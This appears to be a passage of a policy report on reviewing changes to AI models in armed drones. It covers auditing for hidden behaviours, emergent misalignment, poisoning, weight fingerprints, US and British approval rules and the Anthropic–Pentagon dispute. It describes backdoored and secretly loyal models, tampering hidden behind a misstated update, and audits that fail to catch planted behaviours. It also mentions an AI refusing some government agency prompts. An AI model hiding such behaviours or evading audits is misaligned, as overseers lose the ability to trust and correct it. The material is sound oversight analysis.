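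Brief training may reveal hidden behaviours that questioning misses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea that a model needs less training to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one. The researchers train a small part of the model on open examples of the suspected behaviour and measure how quickly it learns. Ten questioning techniques, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish five models with a hidden behaviour from five matching models trained without one, but this brief training distinguished all five pairs. It also distinguished all seven of the AuditBench models they tried from the original, although they had picked those seven partly because the hidden behaviour was clear.

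In the drone example, an examiner could train copies of the old and new models on a few hundred examples of accepting missions at home, and see whether the new one starts accepting them after less training. The examiner would need to suspect that particular behaviour but would not need to know the engineer's trigger phrase. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so its value to an approver is still unknown.

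An approver can also inspect what went into the change. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found, in small samples, that questioning a model from outside detected little of a planted loyalty and that checking the training data worked better.

*AI Integrity* recommends recording where each piece of training data came from and every filter or edit applied to it. It also suggests planting known bad samples to see whether the filters catch them. It warns that in the huge datasets behind the most advanced models, even a filter that removed 99.9% of poisoned text could leave enough to do harm. A fine-tuning update is easier to check because it is smaller. If it contained 6,000 examples, reading them at a minute each would take 100 hours, and software could do a first pass. Some poisoned data looks harmless even to an examiner who knows its purpose, so finding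 nothing wrong is good evidence that the data is clean, but not proof.

These checks all depend on having the old weights, the new training data and a statement of what the update is meant to do, which are easiest to get when someone proposes a change. If the ministry asks for them six months later, the supplier may have deleted the data or produced several more versions. Requiring the supplier to hand them over before the update is installed would give the approver much better evidence than a right to inspect the drones afterwards.

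### Small changes with wide effects

An approval rule will probably exempt minor updates, but the obvious way to define "minor", by the size or subject of the training, looks unsafe. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on just 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that contained security holes. The resulting model also endorsed violence and told users to electrocute themselves, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

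Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also produced it by training models on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. One model trained on bad car advice recommended robbing a bank when a user needed money. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect, so the cause was the bad content rather than fine-tuning itself.

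Fine-tuning misaligns some models much more than others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material. Of the 1,344 answers each gave to questions outside its own subject, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively were misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning each of eight open models on each of 13 training sets to make 104 altered models. They scored the change on a scale from 0, where fine-tuning made no difference, to 1, the worst possible result. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

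The two newest models in that test had the lowest scores, so the problem may be fading, but there are other explanations. The fine-tuning method applied to only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, which could explain its near-zero score. Ministral, at the high end of the scores, became less capable in general, and some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in one model but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues had reported that as few as 120 good examples could repair a misaligned model. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly fast recovery, but the recovery largely disappeared when they made the good answers about as short as the bad ones. A supplier who tells the ministry that further training has fixed a bad update may therefore sincerely believe this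 and be wrong.

It's also unclear how much any of this threatens the drones' home refusal. Emergent misalignment mostly means giving harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao and colleagues saw little change in how their model handled harmful requests, and Domingues and colleagues found only small average changes in how often models refused. But Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning weakened refusals, sometimes with harmless data. Nobody in these studies tested whether a model would accept a mission it used to reject.

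Exempting updates because they are small would be a mistake. If the ministry exempted any single-task update with fewer than 10,000 training examples, Betley's insecure-code training would qualify. Counting how many weights an update alters is no better, because Kane and colleagues could bring out most of their hidden behaviours by training only 5% of the weights. A limit on the share of bad data would also be unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but the code model needed three quarters. An internal warning sign was already rising at 5%, while the ordinary test scores were still at zero.

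The sounder approach is to base exemptions on test results. A small update would get quick approval if it passed the full set of tests, including those on subjects it was not supposed to affect. The choice of tests would still matter. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the insecure-code models scored 0.00 on the eight questions researchers usually ask, yet their answers had become noticeably more discriminatory.

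Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found larger gaps. They trained GPT-4o on data in which a fifth of the examples were bad. The model then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled the bad training data. They asked each question 100 times and repeated the training several times, so the difference was not due to chance. In a further experiment, subsequent training on up to 10,000 good examples did not fully remove the problem. An approver therefore needs to see the new training data in order to include tests that resemble it.

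Some of this review could perhaps take place before anyone fine-tunes the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used signals inside a model before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards. If this result holds up, an approver could ask for a forecast along with the training data and later compare it with the test results.

None of these experiments tested object-recognition models such as the Navy's mine detectors. Bad training data would more likely cause those models to miss mines. The case against a size exemption is strongest for general-purpose language models, where one set of weights handles many tasks.

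### What a fingerprint proves

Checking a model's fingerprint reveals less than an audit does, but it is a far more reliable way to tell whether the model's file has changed. Suppose the ministry approves the drones' weights in March. A technician runs the file through a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, its fingerprint. The ministry stores the code where neither the supplier nor the drone unit can edit it. In June an inspector repeats the calculation on the file in one of the drones, without having to question the model. If anyone has altered even one of the model's billions of numbers, the new code will look completely different. If the codes match, the file is, for all practical purposes, the one the ministry approved.

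A match shows that the model is the same as the approved file, but not that the approved file was sound. If the engineer tampered with the weights in February, before the ministry fingerprinted the file in March, the tampered model will pass every later check, as every drone loyal to Reeves would have in the Prometheus scenario.

A fingerprint also covers only the files used to compute it. *AI Integrity* points out that an attacker could swap the system instructions as well as the weights. If the home refusal is a sentence in those instructions and an officer deletes it, the fingerprint of the weights still matches. The ministry would need separate fingerprints for the instructions and the filters. Units may legitimately change mission settings every day, so a log of who changed what is probably more useful for those settings than a fingerprint.

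When the codes differ, the inspector learns that something changed but not what. Repairing a navigation fault and deleting a refusal would both produce a mismatch. The Navy's weekly retraining would produce one every week, and the inspector could tell whether each change was approved only by looking up the new code in a list of approved versions. Someone also has to verify that the reported code is genuine, since compromised software on a drone could report the March code, so *AI Integrity* favours running the check through a channel that the hardware enforces. It also says that fingerprints work much less well during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare against.

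The report's other recommendations attach some meaning to the code. Developers would keep a signed record for each saved version of a model, listing its data sources, training settings and test results. More than one person would have to authorise a new version before it went into use, and a log would state who approved it, what tests they ran and how the model was supposed to behave. With that record, a matching fingerprint links the file in the drone to a particular set of tests and named people. (Stopping an unapproved version from running at all is a separate job.)

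### From research models to classified systems

All these experiments used commercial or openly available models, and none examined a classified military system. The audits looked for behaviours that appear in text, such as flattery, invented citations and poor advice, but drones also work with camera images, maps and sensor readings. *AI Integrity* warns that someone could alter an autonomous weapon so that it spares targets with a certain visual marking. It is unclear whether any of the methods above would detect such a change.

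The detection rates in these studies could be too high or too low for the drones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually during long training. However, a ministry might be able to do things the contestants could not, such as question the supplier's staff under oath, require the training data by contract and test the drones in a simulator built for their few tasks. Planning around 35.5%, 58.0% or any other figure from these studies would be unwise.

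If the model runs on the supplier's own servers, the ministry may be able only to question it, which is the weakest position for an auditor. Secrecy also limits who can help. Outside researchers have found many of the problems described here by working on models that anyone can download, but only people with clearance could examine the drones' weights. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent an average of 32 hours on each model in the first round and still got four of the five wrong. At that rate, checking one system with weekly updates would take up most of a cleared specialist's working week.

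The ministry also has to decide which version the drones run during the week of the examination. It should usually wait to load the update, because nobody has checked the new rules and the unit at least knows the old version's faults. The exception is an update that urgently tightens the rules.

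## What current military rules require when a system is modified

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, already requires the US armed forces to hold back some changes to armed systems until senior officials have examined them. Its strictest rules apply to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. If the hypothetical drones were American and chose their own targets, they would need the approval of three top officials, known as senior review, at two points.

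Three officials review the weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Before fielding, which means operational use rather than tests or exercises, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The officials check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon has been through realistic tests and a legal review.

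A weapon that changes substantially has to go through both rounds of approval again. The United States therefore requires approval for some rule changes, but it doesn't separate that approval from deployment approval, because the same officials give both.

### When a change needs a new review

The clause on modified weapons covers a system's algorithms, its intended missions, environments and targets, and the enemy countermeasures planners expect. A new version needs a new review if any of these "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

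A big change to a system isn't enough by itself to require a new approval. A lot depends on the wording of the original one. If officials approved drones for destroying armoured vehicles in deserts, a version that sinks boats falls outside the scope. If they approved "autonomous strike missions", it may not. A programme office that expects to make many changes therefore has a good reason to ask for a vague approval.

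The scope test also applies differently to loosening and tightening a system's rules, although this distinction does not appear in the directive. A shorter target list normally falls within what the officials approved, so the unit could stop the drones from attacking anything that resembles an ambulance without seeking new approval.

The directive doesn't say who decides whether a difference is substantial. The armed service that owns a weapon must submit it for any required approval, so in practice the service judges this first. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of department staff, whether a review is necessary, but the group advises only on request. Department guidance must require a service to document any decision that a weapon belongs to a category that never needs senior review. The directive has no matching requirement for a service that decides a modification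 is too small to need review. Someone investigating the drones' update might therefore find no record that anybody had considered whether it needed one.

The categories exempt from the extra review include semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators choose the individual targets or specific groups of targets, and some supervised defensive weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a base. Combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber, must ensure that no one uses or modifies an exempt weapon, without approval, in a way that takes it outside those categories. They must also use every weapon consistently with its testing and approval. Kahn (2023) explains in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that an update that adds autonomy to a weapon triggers the extra review even if the weapon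 has been in use for years.

A commander's duty to prevent a system's rules from being loosened should work well when a supplier or a junior officer makes the change, since the commander can see what the unit's weapons do. It works badly when the commander wants the change, because the commander is then responsible for preventing something they would gain from.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials may also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes only the senior review and its checks. The duties to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it still apply, because they come from other parts of the directive. But those duties are department policy, so the monthly board that the department set up in January to waive non-statutory requirements could perhaps remove them.

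### Testing and legal review of smaller changes

A change that avoids senior review still needs testing. Once a weapon has been through its initial operational tests, "any further changes" require appropriate checks that its critical safety features still work. Testers are supposed to use simulation and other automated tools where they can, and to look for new operating states, or conditions the system could not previously be in. Each new state gets its own tests. If the change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need testing again. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of what could trigger this retesting, so an armed drone that a unit retrained every week would need some form of weekly test.

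On paper, this is broad enough to cover removing the home refusal. But the tests serve the directive's aim of preventing unintended engagements, which it defines as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target. If a commander orders the drones to attack a crowd in the capital and they do, the engagement was intended and, by that standard, the drones worked. The geographic limits also depend on intent, because a weapon has to stay within whatever area its commander and operator have in mind.

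The definition of failure has a similar gap. Its list of possible causes includes human error, coding mistakes, hacking, jamming and decoys, but not obedience to an unlawful order. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the list repeats the one in the 2012 version. The directive sensibly aims to keep weapons under their commanders' control, but it offers little protection against commanders who give unlawful orders.

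Testers could still treat the home refusal as a critical safety feature, since the directive doesn't define the term. If the original approval listed the refusal as one, an update that removed it ought to fail the retest. Listing it would take almost no effort, but this safeguard would also depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who directs much of this retesting. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

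The rule on legal review is broader than the one on senior review. The services must have lawyers review the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with no exception for small changes. The lawyers have to consider domestic law as well as the law of war, so they ought to ask whether the drones may operate inside the United States. They might well still approve the update, because they can find that a weapon is capable of lawful use without predicting what a particular president will do with it. Drones without the refusal would have some lawful uses, since US law generally keeps federal troops out of civilian policing but lets the president use them against an insurrection.

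### The requirement for quick reprogramming

The directive also requires weapons to be easy to change. Tests must confirm that programmers can quickly adapt a weapon's autonomy algorithms to new data. Before fielding, the three officials must verify that reprogramming is fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". This makes sense because a dangerous fault shouldn't take two years to fix.

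However, the wording justifies speed by the need to correct unintended behaviour, and a change's purpose is easy to misstate. The engineer who called the update a navigation fix was claiming this purpose. An honest officer who needed the drones for flood rescue at home could make the same claim, because the drones' refusal would look like unintended behaviour and removing it would look like a timely correction.

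The directive requires the technical ability to update a system quickly, but leaves it mostly to the services to decide who may use that ability. Speed and review therefore conflict less than they seem to, since being able to load an update within an hour doesn't mean that one person should be allowed to do it alone. The directive also doesn't specify whether a quick correction can go ahead while someone determines whether it needs senior review.

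### Five changes to the drones

Suppose the officials approved the drones to run one named model and attack armoured vehicles in a desert war abroad. The directive would probably apply to later changes as follows.

| Change | New senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New target class: boats | Yes | The intended targets differ, and the approval covered only armoured vehicles |
| Wider area: another 50 km of the same desert | Probably not | The missions, targets and conditions are much the same |
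| Edited instructions | Unclear | It depends on what the edit does and on whether instructions count as algorithms |
| Removed home refusal | Unclear | The drones can do more, but nobody has to admit to intending a new mission |
| Replaced model | Probably yes | The algorithms differ, unless the approval already covered the new model |

Extending the area into a crowded city would be different, since the drones would face conditions in which nobody had tested them. Extending it into a desert at home is harder to classify, because the directive seems to use "environment" to mean the conditions in which a weapon operates, and those could be identical on both sides of a border.

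It is unclear how the directive applies to edited instructions, because the department wrote it before anyone was likely to control a weapon with a paragraph of English. The glossary doesn't define "algorithms", so one could argue that the algorithm is the software and the weights, and that the instructions are just data. Often this won't matter, because an edit that adds boats to the targets changes the target set however somebody makes it. It matters a good deal for an edit that changes whose orders the drones accept. Such an edit could move the drones from the defence ministry's command to the president's office without changing their missions, targets, environments or expected countermeasures. If it didn't count as a substantial change to the algorithms, it would need no new senior review, even though it could matter more to a coup than any new target class.

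Removing the drones' refusal to fly missions at home could also avoid review, but for a different reason. The clause concerns intended missions, and the service could truthfully say that it had only removed a restriction and had no plans to fly the drones at home. If the president sent them to the capital six months later, that would look like a decision about how to use an existing weapon rather than a modification. The new weights might still count as a substantial change to the algorithms, but the directive doesn't say how to measure that, and experiments on fine-tuning suggest that the amount of training would be a poor measure.

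Replacing the model is the easiest of the five cases, though the Air Force's plan to make vendors interchangeable complicates it. The officials could examine two flight programs and approve an aircraft with both. That approval would cover switching between the two, but not adding a third.

### Systems outside the directive

The directive doesn't apply to mines, or to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and other things that aren't weapon systems. It would therefore not require the three officials to review an AI hacking tool of the sort coup researchers worry about, however much someone changed it.

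General-purpose models that advise soldiers are usually outside it as well. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described troops using Claude and ChatGPT to find likely targets in the war with Iran, and said Claude had reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. If somebody edited such a model's instructions so that it stopped warning about nearby schools, the edit could affect far more strikes than a change to one drone. No senior review would follow, because the model only makes recommendations.

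*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the department should close this gap by treating the software that links finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring many more rule changes under the directive. It would also give three busy officials much more to review, and they might respond by writing very broad approvals.

### Approvers who all work for one department

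The four officials who share the two rounds of review, the Deputy Secretary who grants waivers and the members of the working group all work for the Defense Department. This hardly weakens the review's protection against a dishonest engineer or a foreign spy, but it weakens it a lot when a president or defence secretary orders the change, because all of these people are subordinates. Requiring three signatures gives three people the chance to refuse, but a president can turn to the next person in line, as Nixon did in 1973.

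The department can also rewrite its own directive, so if a planned change clearly needed senior review, it could raise the threshold instead.

The department may not regard a built-in refusal as a safeguard. A department official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". On that view, removing the home refusal takes away nothing the department was relying on. The official also said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That reading is generous, because US policy, as the Congressional Research Service explains, permits weapons that attack without manual control, provided people exercise judgement about how, when, where and why to use them.

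### How often the review has happened

The public record contains no confirmed senior review. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need one, or the department had waived the review for any that did. In March 2023, Kahn saw no evidence that anything had changed.

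The department has said little publicly since then. In October 2023, officials would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons they had reviewed or planned to review. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the process. Reviews may have taken place in secret, and it would be odd if there had been none, given how quickly the armed forces have been buying drones.

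The clause on modified weapons applies only to weapons that have already passed a senior review. If no weapon had passed one by 2019, nobody had used the clause by then either. There is still no public example of what the department considers a substantial difference, so the answers in the table above are interpretations of the text without precedents to support them.

### What Congress learns

Congress has added reporting duties through the annual US defence policy acts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* adds legal reviews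 to that report and requires notice of waivers.

The waiver rule is now permanent law, under the U.S. Code heading *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*. It gives the secretary 30 days to send written notice and covers any successor to the directive, so the department can't avoid it by reissuing the policy under a new number.

These laws make it harder to grant a waiver quietly, but they don't give Congress a vote, and a notice sent 30 days later may arrive too late to stop a coup. The reports also depend on the department's judgement of what needed approval. If the drones' owner decided that removing the refusal was a minor change, there would be no waiver to disclose and no new approval to list, so the committees would probably hear nothing. Rewriting the directive so that fewer changes needed review would also reduce the number of waivers,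 although Congress would at least learn of the rewrite. Bills now pending would write the review process itself into law.

### The position in December 2026

The 2023 directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued it.

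The yearly review is much more frequent than the ten-year renewal that, as Kahn notes, applies to all department directives. Because that renewal is already a fixed schedule, CSIS slightly overstates the change when it describes the yearly review as the first fixed schedule for revising the policy. If a drone serves for eight years, the rule about modifying it could come up for review eight times.

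Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that 90 days was long enough. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) questioned whether the department had properly analysed how the changes could endanger American troops, and warned that adversaries might manipulate systems fielded in a hurry. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried, telling NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons whatever the new text said. That is a fair reply to worries about malfunctions, but it is less reassuring about the home refusal, because a drone that obeys one person can still be reliable.

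The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This rule targets silent changes by suppliers and would forbid the engineer's navigation fix. It doesn't specify which official has to know or approve, so a change that the president's office ordered would satisfy it. The memorandum also calls for the new directive to favour AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as serving "a lawful objective". A drone that refused an unlawful order would be consistent with that definition, but the memorandum doesn't specify who would judge whether the order was lawful.

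A separate instruction on software took effect on 8 September. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, a human must review and approve any AI-written change that affects functions critical to security or safety. Software teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test their code. If an AI coding assistant had written the drones' update, a person would have had to approve it, provided the refusal counted as safety-critical. Harper doesn't mention any requirement that the reviewer be independent of the development team, so the engineer could perhaps approve the assistant's work.

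The bigger change may be organisational. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component command. The new headquarters does not exist yet. For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained a planning memo of 30 November that calls for a nominee to lead the command by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

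Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could weaken the directive's division of labour. At present, the services mostly develop and modify weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders use them and have to prevent unapproved modifications. Special Operations Command already does both, and the new command might do the same for drones across the armed forces. The officer who wanted the home refusal removed, the programmers who removed it and the staff who decided whether the change was substantial could then all report to the same four-star commander. Senior review would remain outside the command, but would happen only if someone in the command requested it.

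### Article 36 and British rules

The closest thing to an international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under it, a country that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain ratified the treaty in 1998. The United States has not ratified it but has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

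Article 36 doesn't mention modifications, so it applies to the drones only if an updated weapon counts as a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to Article 36 reviews says countries should also review weapons they modify after an earlier review, but the guide isn't binding. Under a strict reading of the guide, lawyers would review every weekly retraining of an armed drone, which seems unlikely to happen.

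The treaty leaves each country to review its own weapons and does not require it to publish the results. The required review also covers only international law. Whether a prime minister may send armed drones against protesters is largely a question of domestic law, so even a careful Article 36 review might barely address the home refusal. The American directive is stronger on this point because its legal reviews must also cover domestic law.

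In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews. The ministry's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Its 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), turns the policy's principles into requirements for people who build and run AI systems. The directive covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, and applies over a system's whole life. It therefore covers a change to a planning tool, which would fall outside Directive 3000.09.

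The British rules differ from the American ones mainly in who decides. JSP 936 makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for AI, so the decision depends more on their assessment of risk than on a fixed panel like the three American officials. A British officer might recognise the danger of deleting a system's refusal, a change no American clause clearly covers, but would still work for the ministry that wanted it deleted.

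## Recorded disputes and unauthorised changes

The largest of the best-documented cases involving an AI's rules was a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the two sides fought first in public and then in court. The others were mistakes and unauthorised edits at AI companies. These cases show what happened when a supplier and a military wanted different limits, and how a company's review of rule changes can fail. None was a coup attempt, so they can't be used to estimate how often someone would tamper with armed drones to seize power.

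### The demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

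In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's in-house AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model might remove the objection about weapons but would do little about the surveillance objection, which is mostly about gaps in the law.

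The department held that the military and its elected leaders should decide how to use a lawful tool. The January strategy memorandum had already ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

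Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced he was directing the department to designate the company. Both allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The following day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

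### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

The two prohibitions were terms in a usage policy, and no software enforced them. Lin calls the policy for military users "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not see how the department used the model. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Claude Gov's training could also have led it to refuse some military requests, but the court record doesn't establish which, if any.

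In a smaller episode in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The limit was in the product itself, and nobody accused the agency of breaking its contract. Anthropic and its partners had to change the technical arrangements before the agency could do its work.

If the ban on domestic missions existed only in the supplier's contract, the hypothetical drones would fly over the capital the first time someone ordered them to, and the supplier might find out from the news. If the supplier had trained the refusal into the weights, the drones would keep refusing, even under a new contract, until someone altered them.

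The dispute over Anthropic's two terms was about permission to use a model. Dropping them would not have been a rule change, because Claude would have behaved the same way afterwards. The dispute is relevant to rule changes mainly because a supplier with such terms has a reason to refuse when the customer asks it to train the next version for a forbidden use.

### Altering, disabling or withholding a deployed model

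Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour in the middle of fighting, if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also described Claude as a black box that might contain backdoors. In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

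Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied by describing how the company delivers its models. Anthropic hands the model to the department or one of its main contractors, and then can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read soldiers' prompts. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so any change means training a new model to replace it. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before the department approves it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

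The department produced no evidence against this account. In the next declaration, a week after the first, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only updates. The department eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

The department's remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly change the next version before delivering it, to suit the company's moral and policy views. This resembles the engineer's navigation fix, but the concern is about a whole company rather than one engineer. Lin found no articulable reason to think Anthropic had tried this or planned to, and noted that the department had offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such a change. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

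In experiments on altered models, auditors often failed to find behaviours that researchers had planted. These results support the department's general worry better than its lawyers did, but the department didn't submit any such evidence, and Lin had to rule on what it submitted. However, the worry applies to every supplier, so replacing Anthropic with another company doesn't remove it.

Anthropic could also have withheld its help, and the two sides disagreed about what had happened. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Lin saw it as an offer to allow exceptions to a usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations. Whatever the company intended, having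 to call it during a mission is a serious burden for an officer.

Michael's other example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's view that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department the company had no objection to that use. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

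If a supplier stops working with the military, a model the military already holds keeps working but becomes outdated. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave this point a lot of weight. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Similarly, a drone supplier could not ground the ministry's fleet by refusing to remove the home refusal. The drones would still fly abroad and refuse at home until the ministry found someone else to retrain them.

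These findings are about how Anthropic delivered Claude and don't apply to every supplier. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own safety filters for the military in the cloud, so it can presumably change what they let through while a system is in use.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth relied on two laws for the designation, so the company had to challenge it in two different courts. Lin temporarily blocked the designation under one law on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend it under the other. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military AI supplies during a war.

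| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Manipulation as well, which on the majority's reading needs no bad motive |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
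| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and held that a company does not become an adversary by insisting openly on its terms. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She did not order the department to use Claude, and nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

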